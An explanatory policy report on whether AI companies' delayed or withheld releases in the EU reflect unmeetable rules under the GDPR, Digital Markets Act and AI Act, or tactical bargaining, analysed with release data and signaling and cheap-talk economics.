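# Regulatory exit and withheld AI releases: unmeetable rules or bargaining tactics

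## What counts as a regulatory exit, and how can a mandate be mismatched?

A regulatory exit occurs when a firm withdraws itself, a product or a feature from a jurisdiction in response to a rule, or announces that it will. Artificial intelligence (AI) companies have made several such moves in the European Union, and people disagree about what they mean. A withdrawal may show that the rule required something firms could not do, or it may be a way to get the rule changed. It can also be both, because a rule that is hard to meet still gives a firm good grounds to bargain.

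Siri AI, the rebuilt voice assistant that Apple introduced in June 2026, is a clear example. It is available on iPhones in the United States but not in the EU. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law, in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), and gave no date for a launch on the iPhone or iPad. Late in the year there was still no date, according to Fakti.bg's *Apple includes news media in Siri AI responses*. Siri AI does run in the EU on the Mac and the Vision Pro headset, which are not subject to the same requirements under the Act, according to 9to5Mac's *The new Siri won’t be available on iPhones in the EU* (2026). (It is missing from the Apple Watch only because the watch needs a paired iPhone that has it.) The delay matches the law's coverage quite closely, which is decent evidence that the law is the cause, but this doesn't show whether Apple could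 have complied.

### Forms of exit, from a threat to a departure

In the mildest form of regulatory exit, a firm publicly threatens to withdraw if a rule passes or stays as it is, but users lose nothing yet.

A delay means that users get the product later. OpenAI launched its always-on agents, called dots, on 29 September 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) excluded Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK "at launch" and gave no reason. iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers* reports that OpenAI included all three when it later opened dots to its cheaper Plus plan. Switzerland and the UK are outside the EU, so EU law alone does not obviously explain the exclusion.

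When a feature is removed, the product stays on sale without that function. Siri AI is an example, because Apple still sells iPhones in every EU country. A withheld product is a larger loss, because the firm launches it in some places and deliberately does not offer it at all in others. Often, people can tell a delayed product from a withheld one only in hindsight. In mid-October, Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (2026) listed Siri, Meta's Muse and dots together as products launched in the US and largely missing from the EU, but dots turned out to be only delayed. Apple's headline uses the word "delayed", but users can't tell a delay from a refusal when there is no date.

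A developer can also exit through a licence that excludes a territory. It publishes a model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, as files for others to download and run, but the licence denies people or companies in that territory the right to use them. This exit is mainly legal because the files still cross borders easily, so a cautious company's lawyers will respect the licence but a hobbyist may not notice it. The most extreme exit is full departure, where the firm stops serving the jurisdiction.

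The order is only a rough ranking. A two-year delay can hurt users more than the permanent loss of a minor feature.

A switch to open weights does not fit on this scale. If a firm that used to run a model on its own servers responds to a rule by publishing the weights, nobody loses access to the model, but the form of release changes, and perhaps the firm's legal position does too. The EU's AI Act exempts some open-source models from some duties. But according to Mondaq's summary, the Act also treats the way a firm distributes a powerful model and the possibility of removing its safeguards as factors in the model's risk, and the accompanying guidance suggests restricting public release of the parameters as one way to reduce that risk. Publishing weights may therefore lighten a firm's duties, leave them unchanged, or make them harder to meet.

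Some missing products are not exits from the local rules. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a technical report from the Centre for the Governance of AI that has not been formally peer reviewed, attributes nine delays or non-releases mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that was not ready. Anthropic limited its Mythos model to vetted partners, citing the risk of misuse, which is a restriction based on who the user is rather than where they are. Anthropic then withdrew the trusted-access version of Mythos, along with its widely available model Fable, because of US export controls. That withdrawal was a response to regulation, but since the rule was American, it isn't evidence about whether European law is workable.

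### Five reasons a firm might not comply

A mandate is a legally binding requirement with a penalty for breach. It is mismatched when it requires something the regulated firms cannot do, do not know how to do, or cannot do by the deadline. Firms tend to describe five different situations in the same words, and separating them helps show whether a particular mandate is mismatched. The examples below are invented.

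*No known method exists.* A country orders every chatbot provider to guarantee that its chatbot will never state a falsehood about a living person. Providers know ways to make such errors rarer, but none knows how to prevent them entirely, and even a rare error would violate the statute.

*A method exists, but firms can't complete it by the deadline.* For example, a legislature might require in March that every AI hiring tool hold a certificate from an accredited auditor by June. The audit is well understood but takes four months, and the country has two accredited auditors for forty firms. If each auditor handles one firm at a time, the last firms will get their certificates after 80 months.

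*The firm cannot tell what would comply.* A law requires "appropriate safeguards" for voice recordings, but the regulator has published no guidance. Three firms with the same safeguards each ask a different regional office whether they comply, and they get three different answers. One of the firms may already comply, but it can find out only by launching and waiting to see whether it is fined.

*Compliance costs more than the market is worth.* A translation app has 3,000 customers in a small country, each paying €20 a year. A new rule requires a yearly audit that costs €200,000. The firm knows how to comply and could do so in time, but the audit would cost more than three times its income from that country.

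*Compliance is affordable but harms the business model.* A travel assistant recommends hotels, and hotels pay for a higher place in the list. A rule requires the firm to ignore those payments when it ranks hotels. An engineer could make the change in a week, but the firm would lose a third of its revenue.

The impossible guarantee and the impossible deadline are both mismatches, and both are capacity gaps, because firms have no method, tool or procedure for complying in time. More time would fix the auditing rule but not the chatbot rule. Firms can also cause the deadline problem themselves. A company that ignores a law for two years and starts work a month before it applies will truthfully report that it cannot finish.

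The travel assistant's rule is not mismatched. The firm can comply, and the legislature may have intended the lost revenue if it thought that paid rankings mislead customers. A *tactical exit* is a threat or withdrawal by a firm that could comply, made to obtain a weaker rule or an exemption. If the firm closes its local service and lets it be known that it will return once the payments are legal again, it is bargaining, and its withdrawal is a tactical exit. If it closes the service quietly and asks for nothing, it has made a commercial decision.

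People reasonably disagree about the remaining cases, unclear rules and unprofitable ones. A firm facing an unclear rule can fairly say that it does not know how to comply, which is part of the definition of a mismatch. The regulator can answer that a careful firm would adopt the strictest plausible reading and launch. That answer is strong if the strictest reading only requires deleting a few data fields, but if it requires retraining the model without most of its data, the uncertainty has much the same effect as a prohibition.

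If firms launch after a regulator explains an unclear rule without relaxing it, the uncertainty was probably the obstacle. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* finds that delays and non-releases have generally become less common over time. The paper suggests that this may be because data protection guidance became clearer, or because AI companies matured commercially and set up proper compliance departments. The trend alone is not enough to tell these causes apart.

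Whether an unprofitable rule is mismatched depends on whose ability to comply counts. The translation app can comply in the sense that nothing physically or legally prevents it. But a rule that drives every small firm out of the market does not fit small firms, even if it fits large ones. A legislature that wanted small firms to stay has made a mistake, though one that considered the audit essential might accept their departure. Firms can also exaggerate costs more easily than physical impossibilities, and part of a firm's compliance cost may come from how it chose to build its product.

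Whether a mandate is mismatched depends on what the regulated firms in general can do. If thirty-nine of forty hiring firms get their certificates and one does not, the problem is more likely to lie with that firm than with the mandate.

### The three EU laws that firms blame

Firms most often cite the EU's data protection rules, the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act as reasons for late or missing products in Europe, according to Euronews (2026). The three laws impose quite different requirements, and a general complaint about "EU regulation" usually leaves unclear which one is at issue.

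The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. A firm needs a legal ground for each use of such data, such as the person's consent or a "legitimate interest" of the firm that the person's own interests do not outweigh. The law affects AI developers when they train a model on text or pictures that contain personal data, and when they use what customers type. OpenAI, for example, began piloting advertising in ChatGPT in the US in February 2026 but brought it to 31 European markets only on 24 August, after several other countries. Digiday's *OpenAI’s ads business hits Europe at the six month mark* links the slower start to the GDPR, which requires explicit consent for personalised targeting unless the company can show a legitimate interest. Because terms such as "legitimate interest"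 need interpretation, one would expect legal uncertainty to matter most under the GDPR.

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) aims to give rivals access to the platforms of *gatekeepers*, large firms that the European Commission designates, whose duties began in March 2024. Article 6(7), on access to operating system features, matters most for AI assistants. *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI Without Closing the Door* (Bologa, 2026) describes the Commission's decision of 16 July 2026 on Google's Android, which requires Google to open 11 features to rival AI services. These include information across apps, and tools that let an assistant take action. Google may set eligibility conditions for only five of the 11 features, and it has appealed. The Act allows a gatekeeper to protect the integrity of its system if the measures are justified, strictly necessary and proportionate, terms that leave much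 room for argument. The DMA is the law most likely to produce the travel-assistant situation, because its purpose is to take an advantage away from the firm that must comply.

The AI Act regulates AI as such. Its best-known duties concern "high-risk" uses such as credit scoring, but most model releases are affected by its duties on general-purpose AI models. The Act defines these as models trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale, which show significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks (Radel-Cormann, 2025, *Early application of the AI Act*). The large language models behind ChatGPT and its competitors qualify. Duties on these models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the article on fines did not apply until 2 August 2026 (EU AI Act, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*). Since then, the Commission has been able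 to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a provider with €20 billion in yearly sales, 3% is €600 million.

For a year, suppliers of general-purpose models had duties under the Act, but the Commission could not yet penalise breaches. Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* reports that models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, to give suppliers time to adapt them. A voluntary Code of Practice, available since July 2025, addresses uncertainty about how to comply. It covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the Commission accepts it as a way to demonstrate compliance.

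A shortage of exits does not prove that a rule fits the firms under it, because firms can also stay in the market and comply badly. The Act requires providers to publish a summary of their training data. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found that some published summaries left out required details, such as the names of the crawlers that collect web pages, and that others used vague wording.

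### Two ways to misread a missing product

The five situations look much the same from outside because in each one a product is missing and the firm blames the law. Few companies would say publicly that they could comply but prefer to keep revenue such as hotel commissions. Regulators are biased too, because admitting that nobody can meet a rule means admitting that it was badly drafted.

A regulator can mistake inability for unwillingness. If it decides that the forty hiring firms are bluffing and keeps the June deadline, the firms leave and the public loses their tools without gaining any audited ones. A legislature can make the opposite mistake. If it believes the travel firm's claim that neutral ranking is technically unworkable, it gives up a rule the firm could have met with a week of engineering.

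Both readings of the Siri AI case were circulating within days of Apple's announcement. Nicolas (2026) reported in *Siri AI (nicht) in Europa* that critics saw a deliberate strategy to put pressure on the EU. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said instead that Apple "was simply unable to develop interoperability solutions" that met EU standards, in a reply quoted in Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*. He was blaming Apple's engineering, not conceding that the law asks too much. Apple said that it had designed a solution, and that the Commission had rejected a plan to launch Siri AI at once and phase the solution in over 18 months. On Apple's account, the problem is partly a lack of time and partly a disagreement over what the law means, while its critics think it could comply but would rather not.

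## How often are AI models delayed or withheld, and which rules are responsible?

About one in nine language models from four leading American companies has reached the EU later than the US, or has never reached it, according to *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*. For the paper, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) collected 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and compared their availability in the EU and the UK with that in the US. They used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay or non-release.

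| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Late or missing releases, all four companies | 11% | 7% |
| Late or missing releases, Meta only | about 26% | about 15% |
| Wait for the top-ranked model of the day | 71 days (Claude 3 Opus, web app only) | none |

The percentages combine models that came late with models that never came, so they are a poor guide to how much Europeans lost. The last row is a better guide. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which ranks models by combining their scores on many benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus held first place while Europeans waited for it, but they waited only for the web app. Developers in the EU could already build the model into their own software through its API, which opened there at the same time as in the US.

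The web app and the API offered the same model, trained on the same data, so an objection to the training data would have applied to both. The web app's delay probably had to do with running a consumer service, such as handling people's conversations lawfully or simply being ready to support new customers.

Meta's rate is more than twice the average, so the rate for the other three companies together must be below 11%.

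### What held the models up

The researchers found 68 delays and non-releases across the two markets. They seem to have counted a model twice if it was late or missing in both, since 11% and 7% of 375 come to about 41 and 26. They attributed 56 cases mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes. The published summary gives no cause for the remaining three, so regulation accounts for between 82% and 87% of the cases, depending on how those three are classified.

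Markeviciute (2026) wrote in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that EU data protection rules had delayed or blocked 11% of releases. This overstates the finding, because the 11% includes models that companies held back for other reasons. If regulation caused the same share of delays in the EU as in the two markets together, it held up about 9% of releases there, and data protection rules alone held up somewhat fewer.

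Data protection was still the main regulatory barrier, especially where companies trained models on personal data. In 2024 the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) described the legal basis for training language models on Europeans' data as unclear. It also reported that Google had postponed the European launch of its Bard chatbot in 2023 after the Irish Data Protection Commission expressed concerns. Bard is unusually good evidence that data protection law delayed a release, because a regulator had raised the problem and the evidence doesn't depend on Google's own account.

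Models that handle images, audio or live video seem to have faced greater barriers than text models, and Meta's withheld multimodal models are the best-known example. One plausible reason is that a face or voice identifies a person more directly than most text does.

The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act, or any other law besides data protection, caused a delay. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) led with this contrast but also reported the researchers' caution that enforcing the AI Act could create barriers later. That caution is justified, because the Act's duties on general-purpose models covered only the last ten months of an eight-year dataset, and the Commission could not yet fine anyone for breaking them. The study was unlikely to detect any effect of the Digital Markets Act, because that law governs gatekeepers' platforms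 and the researchers counted models.

### Why the UK waited less

Since leaving the EU, the UK has kept data protection law broadly similar to the GDPR. If the wording of that law had been the only obstacle, companies would have held back about as many models from each market. GovAI attributes the gap to EU regulators enforcing the law more aggressively and taking longer to clarify how it applies to training and running language models. If that is right, a good part of the EU's delays came from legal uncertainty and fear of penalties rather than from a requirement nobody could meet.

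The gap between the EU and the UK has other possible explanations. Some EU laws that have no effect in the UK can produce the same pattern. For example, ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri* notes that Apple's restrictions on Siri AI do not extend to the UK. A company that wanted to change the law would also have more to gain by withholding models from the EU, which is the larger market. According to CEPA, many European policymakers believed that companies were slowing their launches to make a political point, while the companies insisted they were only being prudent. The gap cannot settle that dispute, because a cautious firm and a bargaining firm would both hold back more in the stricter market.

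Delays declined until, in the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model from either market. The two explanations for the decline are hard to separate because guidance became clearer and the companies matured over the same years. While regulators worked out how data protection law applies to language models, companies that had mostly published research began selling subscriptions. Every week without European customers then cost them money, which gave them a reason to hire lawyers who could prevent delays.

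The timing of the drop in delays could help show whether guidance or commercial maturity caused it. If guidance did, delays should have fallen for all four companies soon after regulators published it. If commercial maturity did, each company's delays should have fallen when that company began to earn substantial revenue in Europe, whatever regulators were doing at the time.

Either way, the trend is evidence against the claim that language models cannot comply with the GDPR. The companies had stopped delaying their public models before the EU passed the Digital Omnibus, a package intended partly to make data rules more workable for AI. According to Markeviciute, the European Parliament was still considering it in July 2026. This does not prove that the models they launched complied with the law, since a company can also launch a model and risk enforcement.

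### How far the count can be trusted

The GovAI report has had no formal peer review, and its researchers call their attributions tentative. Its main weakness is that they had to rely on public sources, many of them written by the companies themselves. The delay of OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT, shows how little such sources can reveal. When the feature was late in Europe in October 2024, Euronews suggested that concerns about the GDPR might be the reason. OpenAI's spokesperson said only that Europe was a key region and that the company was committed to working with European institutions. Because that statement gave no reason for the delay, anyone classifying it would have had only Euronews's suggestion to go on.

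Errors of this kind probably do not overturn the main result. The researchers would have to be wrong about 22 of the 56 regulatory cases before regulatory cases were no longer the majority. But even correct attributions would not show whether a firm was unable to comply or preferred not to. The label "mainly regulatory" covers both a rule that no engineer knows how to satisfy and one that costs a firm its hotel commissions. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, said that policymakers should treat delayed access as one factor when they design AI rules. The data support that advice but do not identify which rules were badly designed.

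Using the US as a baseline probably hides some effects of European law. If a company postpones a launch everywhere to satisfy a European regulator, the model launches in the EU and the US on the same day and the count shows no delay. A company can also launch on time in the EU with fewer functions.

The count also leaves out features and products built on models, where the waits have often been much longer. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reported in April 2025 that Meta's AI chatbots in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram had reached the EU 18 months after the US. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, had arrived nine months late and in only eight member states. TechRepublic attributed such delays to regulation, but EU law applies in all 27 member states, so it alone does not explain why Google launched AI Overviews in only eight. National regulators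 differ somewhat, but language support or an ordinary staged launch seems at least as likely an explanation.

### Releases since August 2026

The dataset ends two months before the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. The main releases since then include OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and several Muse models from Meta. Marketplace's mid-October list of products missing from the EU included Muse but none of the OpenAI, Anthropic or Google models. Their absence from the list is weak evidence that they reached Europe as usual, because a short news item may not name every missing product. It also doesn't show whether Europeans got them on the same date or with the same functions.

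Meta uses the name Muse for both a family of models and an AI agent that it launched in September. Marketplace described dots as a competitor to Muse, so it presumably meant the agent. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, reports that Meta released its most capable model, Muse Wonder, to developers on 12 October through its API and its Muse Code product. The same model will power the paid tier of the agent. If European developers can use that API, Muse repeats the pattern of Claude 3 Opus, where the model was available but the consumer product was not. For Constantin, the main European question is whether Meta will publish the weights, which it had not decided, because this affects the documentation it must provide under the AI Act.

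The products that were clearly late or missing in Europe in the autumn of 2026 were assistants and agents, including Siri AI, Muse and dots. A count of model releases would include none of them, so an updated GovAI dataset could show no delays for that period.

Max von Thun, who directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, an antitrust think tank, told Marketplace that strict EU technology laws were responsible for the delays. He has no obvious reason to repeat the industry's argument, which makes his view more credible. But his explanation covers several laws at once, and OpenAI also initially kept dots from Switzerland and the UK, which are outside the EU.

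The AI Act's fines have not visibly slowed the release of new models in general. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes new flagships that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released within ten days of one another, more than three months after the fines became possible. It lists the models by price and platform, not by country, so it does not show whether Europeans can get them on equal terms. The one restriction on buyers it records is that Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to verified organisations.

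### Models withheld for security reasons

Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, which anyone can buy, but it has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. According to TecAdmin, an organisation can get it by passing one of Anthropic's verification programmes, and large business customers can use it through a security product. GovAI's researchers discuss two similar trusted-access releases from OpenAI, GPT 5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind, separately from delays to public models. This separation makes sense because the developer restricts access for its own reasons, which need not involve a European mandate.

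Restricting a model to certain users can still favour some places over others. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, reports that Anthropic first shared Mythos with selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, through a programme called Project Glasswing. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, petitioned for weeks to join and had only recently been admitted by mid-June. By then the UK's AI Security Institute had already tested a preview version and found that it completed expert-level cybersecurity tasks more than 70% of the time. European data protection law does not explain this difference well, since the UK has much the same law.

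The US government then intervened, but accounts of what it ordered differ. CEPS reports that Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with stronger safeguards, and that the government ordered both models offline worldwide three days later. The stated reason was a claimed jailbreak, a way to get around the safeguards. *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026), an AFP news agency report in Digital Journal, instead describes a restriction on foreign nationals that Anthropic could not reliably comply with, so it shut off all access itself. GovAI attributes the withdrawal to US export controls, which fits AFP's version better.

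If the US government ordered a complete shutdown, Anthropic obeyed. If the order barred only foreign nationals, Anthropic was claiming that it lacked the capacity to exclude only them, which is plausible. An online service can estimate a user's location, but a French citizen working in Boston is still a foreign national. Anthropic would have needed a reliable way to check the citizenship of its subscribers and its business customers' employees, and it had almost no time to build one. American users lost the models too, so the withdrawal was not aimed at Europe.

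AFP reported in the same 26 June article that OpenAI had limited the preview of a new model to the US. This came soon after the order to Anthropic, so it probably had more to do with Washington's security concerns than with European law. To a user in Madrid it would have looked like a delay caused by the GDPR, but changing the GDPR would not have brought the model to Spain.

Europeans eventually got access, after a three-month wait according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). By November, Anthropic was selling Fable 5.2 through its own apps and several cloud platforms. GovAI's researchers think US national security concerns may now limit European access more than regulation does. The events of June support this view for models, but US security policy does not explain why Siri AI is missing from European iPhones.

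## When does a threat or a withdrawal tell a regulator anything?

Counting missing products can show that a rule caused a delay, but not whether the firm could have complied. The firm usually has a fair idea, because its engineers know roughly how long a redesign would take and what it would cost. The regulator knows mostly what the firm discloses. Economists call this hidden information. Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, worked out how a regulator should treat a monopoly whose costs it doesn't know.

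A regulator cannot rely on asking the firm, because a firm that reports high costs may get a weaker rule. A monopolist is reluctant to release accurate estimates of its costs, according to lecture notes from the Kellogg School of Management. The regulator therefore has to learn from what the firm does. A threat or a withdrawal is useful evidence only to the extent that a firm able to comply would have acted differently.

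### Complaining and leaving

The economist Albert Hirschman divided people's active responses to a disappointing organisation into *voice*, which means complaining while remaining a member or customer, and *exit*, which means taking one's business elsewhere (*Exit, Voice, and the State*, 1978). Answering a public consultation is voice, withdrawing a product is exit, and threatening to withdraw one is voice backed by the possibility of exit. A firm can use voice to explain exactly what is wrong with a rule, but it gives up little by doing so. It usually gives up more by exiting, but withdrawal alone doesn't explain the problem, so firms tend to give their reasons in a press release.

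Hirschman traced a long disagreement about whether exit improves government. In the eighteenth century, Montesquieu welcomed the bill of exchange, a written order to pay money in another place, because it let traders send wealth abroad without a trace. He thought that rulers who could no longer seize property at will would have to govern better. Adam Smith argued that owners of capital would move it away from a burdensome tax. Hirschman accepted that exit could restrain arbitrary rulers, but noted that in his own time capital often fled countries that planned to tax the rich or distribute growth more fairly. The threat of flight could then block reform. A departure alone therefore does not show whether the policy was bad.

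He also expected the largest countries to be less exposed, because owners of capital there feel they have nowhere else to go and try to influence opinion and policy instead. By that reasoning, AI firms should mostly lobby in a market as big as the EU and seldom leave it. But withholding an AI product is only loosely comparable to capital flight. A company can withhold one assistant, keep selling everything else, and release the assistant there later. This is much cheaper and easier to reverse than moving a factory, so it is a practical tactic even in a large market.

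### Why a threat is weak evidence

Economists use the term *cheap talk* for statements that require no sacrifice from the speaker and that the listener cannot check. How much the listener can learn depends on how closely the two sides' interests align. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, cheap talk can reveal everything when interests coincide and is worthless when they are completely opposed. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) studies the cases in between and finds that the informed side reveals only a range that contains the true value.

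In an invented example, a firm needs between zero and 20 extra months to comply with a rule, and the regulator considers every length equally likely. The regulator wants to grant exactly what the firm needs, but the firm wants two months more than it needs. Each side dislikes an extension that is longer than it wants as much as one that is shorter by the same amount.

If the regulator believed exact figures, a firm that needed eight months would ask for ten. The regulator would learn to subtract two, the firm would then ask for 12, and the figures would become meaningless. But two vague messages can remain credible. Firms that need less than six months say "we need a short extension", and firms that need more say "we need a long one". The regulator grants three months for the first message and 13 for the second, the midpoint of each range. A firm that needs exactly six months would like eight,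 which is five months from either grant, so it has no preference between the messages. Every other firm does better by telling the truth. If firms wanted at least five months more than they needed, even these two messages would not be credible, and the regulator would learn nothing.

"We will have to leave" is a vague message of this kind. A regulator can learn something from it, because the firm wants to sell its product and the regulator usually wants the public to have it. The regulator learns less the more often firms that could comply would say the same thing.

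Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can be used to calculate how much a threat should change a regulator's estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that the regulator starts with a 30% chance that a rule is unmeetable, meaning that the firm cannot comply in time. The firm would threaten to leave 90% of the time if the rule is unmeetable and 60% of the time if it is not. In 1,000 such disputes, the firm would make 270 threats over the 300 unmeetable rules and 420 over the other 700. Since 270 of the 690 threats would concern an unmeetable rule, a threat raises the chance from 30% to only 39%.

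Silence would be stronger evidence that a firm can meet the rule than a threat would be that it can't. Firms would make no threat in 310 of the disputes, and the rule would be unmeetable in only 30 of those, so the chance of an unmeetable rule would fall to about 10%.

Threats from several firms can be stronger evidence than a threat from one. If five firms decided independently, and each was as likely to threaten as the firm above, five threats would raise the chance to 76%. But their decisions are rarely independent, because a weaker rule would help all five, so each is tempted to exaggerate. A joint letter from their trade association might be only slightly stronger evidence than a single threat.

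### Credible threats and real inability

A firm that threatens to abandon a profitable market would hurt itself by following through, which weakens the threat. Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that to make such a threat believable, the person making it must give up some freedom to back down.

Schelling gave the example of a man who wants to pay only $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller has no reason to believe that $16,000 is his limit. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. Buying the house for $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, more than it is worth to him, and the seller can see this. A chief executive can do something similar by telling shareholders and journalists that the company will never launch under a particular rule. Backing down would then be embarrassing, which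 makes the threat more credible.

However, a credible threat to leave is not evidence that a firm is unable to comply, because a firm that could comply next week can still bind itself to leave. The regulator has to estimate the firm's ability to comply separately from the likelihood that it will leave.

A firm that truthfully says it will miss a deadline may have started work late on purpose. Schelling described a tactic that Arthur Smithies called "coercive deficiency", in which an agency deliberately spends its annual budget so early that its need for more money becomes irresistible. A firm that put off compliance work in the same way would gain leverage from a real inability to comply. The regulator therefore needs to know when the firm started work, as well as whether it can comply today.

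*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from statements that anyone can invent freely to evidence that a party can withhold but cannot falsify. A press release is near the first end, a formal filing with penalties for false statements is closer to the second, and audited accounts are closer still. Schelling noted that penalties for fraud can help an honest party by making its evidence more convincing. A firm that cannot comply therefore has a reason to open its engineering records to the regulator. If it refuses, that is some evidence that it could comply, though it may be protecting trade secrets.

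### Why a costly withdrawal is better evidence

Leaving a market usually costs a company more than threatening to leave, but that cost alone does not make a withdrawal informative. Spence showed in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) that an action distinguishes two groups only if it costs one group more than the other.

His example has two groups of workers, one worth 1 to an employer and the other worth 2. The employer cannot tell them apart but can see how much education each worker has. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5, perhaps because studying is easier for them. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers would keep only 0.5 after the cost of studying, compared with 1 if they didn't study, so they don't. More productive workers would keep 1.25, so they study. The employer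 can then tell the groups apart, even though education does not make anyone more productive in this example. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

In the same way, a withdrawal can help a regulator distinguish firms that could comply from those that could not. In a profitable market, a firm that could comply loses much more by leaving, because it gives up lawful profit every month it stays away, while a firm that could not comply would have had to operate illegally and risk fines. If the market is small or the product earns little there, both firms lose almost nothing by leaving, so a withdrawal no longer helps the regulator tell them apart.

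| What the firm does | How often, if the rule is unmeetable | How often, if it is not | Chance that the rule is unmeetable, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatens to leave | 90% | 60% | 39% |
| Withdraws at high cost | 80% | 10% | 77% |
| Withdraws at low cost | 80% | 50% | 41% |

In 1,000 disputes, firms would make a costly withdrawal 240 times under a rule they couldn't meet and 70 times under one they could, so the chance that the rule is unmeetable after such a withdrawal is 77% (240 of 310). If withdrawal is cheap, the 70 rises to 350 and the chance falls to 41% (240 of 590). A cheap withdrawal is therefore hardly better evidence of an unmeetable rule than a threat is, even though users have lost the product.

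The only figure that differs between the two withdrawals is how often a firm that could comply would leave anyway. It is also the hardest to estimate, because it depends on profits and plans that the firm keeps private. One clue is how much of its business the firm has given up. Withholding a feature such as Siri AI while still selling the phone presumably costs much less than withdrawing the phone would.

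The conclusion also depends on the official's starting estimate. An official who first put the chance that the rule was unmeetable at 10% would raise it to only 47% after the same costly withdrawal. Two officials can therefore see the same evidence, reason correctly, and still disagree about whether the rule is probably unmeetable.

When a firm leaves a market, the regulator may never find out whether it could have complied with the rules. In Spence's model, an employer hires people and later learns how productive they are, which corrects mistaken beliefs. But he noted that when some kinds of applicant stay out of the market, the employer gets no such data on them. Similarly, if a regulator wrongly treats an exit as a bluff and the firm stays away, nobody observes the failed attempt to comply that would have exposed the mistake.

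### When a tactical exit pays

A firm that loses a lot by leaving may still be leaving as a tactic, because a weaker rule may be worth more to it than the loss. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a firm earns a profit of $40 million a month in a jurisdiction and that meeting a new rule would cost it $2 billion. The firm could afford to comply, because the cost equals a little over four years of profit there and it expects to stay much longer.

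The firm considers withdrawing for five months, at a cost of $200 million, and then returning whatever happens. It believes that withdrawing would raise its chance of avoiding the $2 billion compliance cost by 15 percentage points, which is worth $300 million on average. Its expected net gain is therefore $100 million. A regulator who saw only the $200 million loss might conclude that it was too large for the withdrawal to be a bluff.

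If the firm earned $90 million a month, the same absence would cost $450 million and no longer pay. The break-even point is $60 million a month. At the original $40 million, a planned absence of more than seven and a half months would not pay either, so a longer exit is generally better evidence that the firm cannot comply. But a firm may stay away longer than it planned. After seven months it cannot recover its past losses, and it may stay away for another month if it thinks a concession is close.

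The 15-point improvement in the firm's chances is the least reliable figure, because a withdrawal can anger legislators and make them less willing to compromise. If the improvement were only eight points, the expected gain would be $160 million, less than the cost of leaving.

A competitor that stays in the market can keep some of the customers it wins, even after the departing firm returns. If the returning firm earned a fifth less for two years, it would lose a further $192 million, bringing the total cost of the exit to $392 million. A rival's launch is also direct evidence that the rule can be met, provided that the rival complies and has a similar product, and the departing firm cannot easily manipulate this evidence. If every competitor left too, no firm would lose customers to the others and the public would have no substitute, so the regulator would face more pressure. Yet each firm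 would prefer that the others leave, since a firm that stayed would keep earning and still benefit if the rule were weakened. An agreement to leave together could also break competition law.

Exits from larger markets cost firms more and are therefore more informative, which fits Hirschman's view that size protects a country. Profit depends on the number of customers, while the cost of redesigning a product often does not. In a market a tenth as large, the five-month exit would cost only $20 million, so it would be weak evidence of a capacity gap. The firm might also leave for good with no intention of bargaining, because the $2 billion redesign would take more than 41 years of profit to repay.

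That protection is weaker when the cost of a rule grows with the size of the market. Suppose a rule would take a third of the firm's monthly profit, as a ban on paid rankings might, and a five-month absence raises the firm's chance of avoiding the rule by 15 percentage points. That better chance is worth 5% of monthly profit for every month the firm expects to operate, so the firm would recover the five months of lost profit after 100 months, whatever the market's size.

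A firm may care less about one jurisdiction than about the precedent its rule sets for others that would copy it. Suppose defeating the rule would also save the firm $2 billion elsewhere. The expected gain from leaving would then double to $600 million, and leaving would be worthwhile even if it cost $90 million a month. This makes a costly withdrawal weaker evidence than it looks, because the firm is willing to lose money locally to protect its business abroad. The effect is smaller if one redesign would satisfy several countries, since the copied rules would then add little cost.

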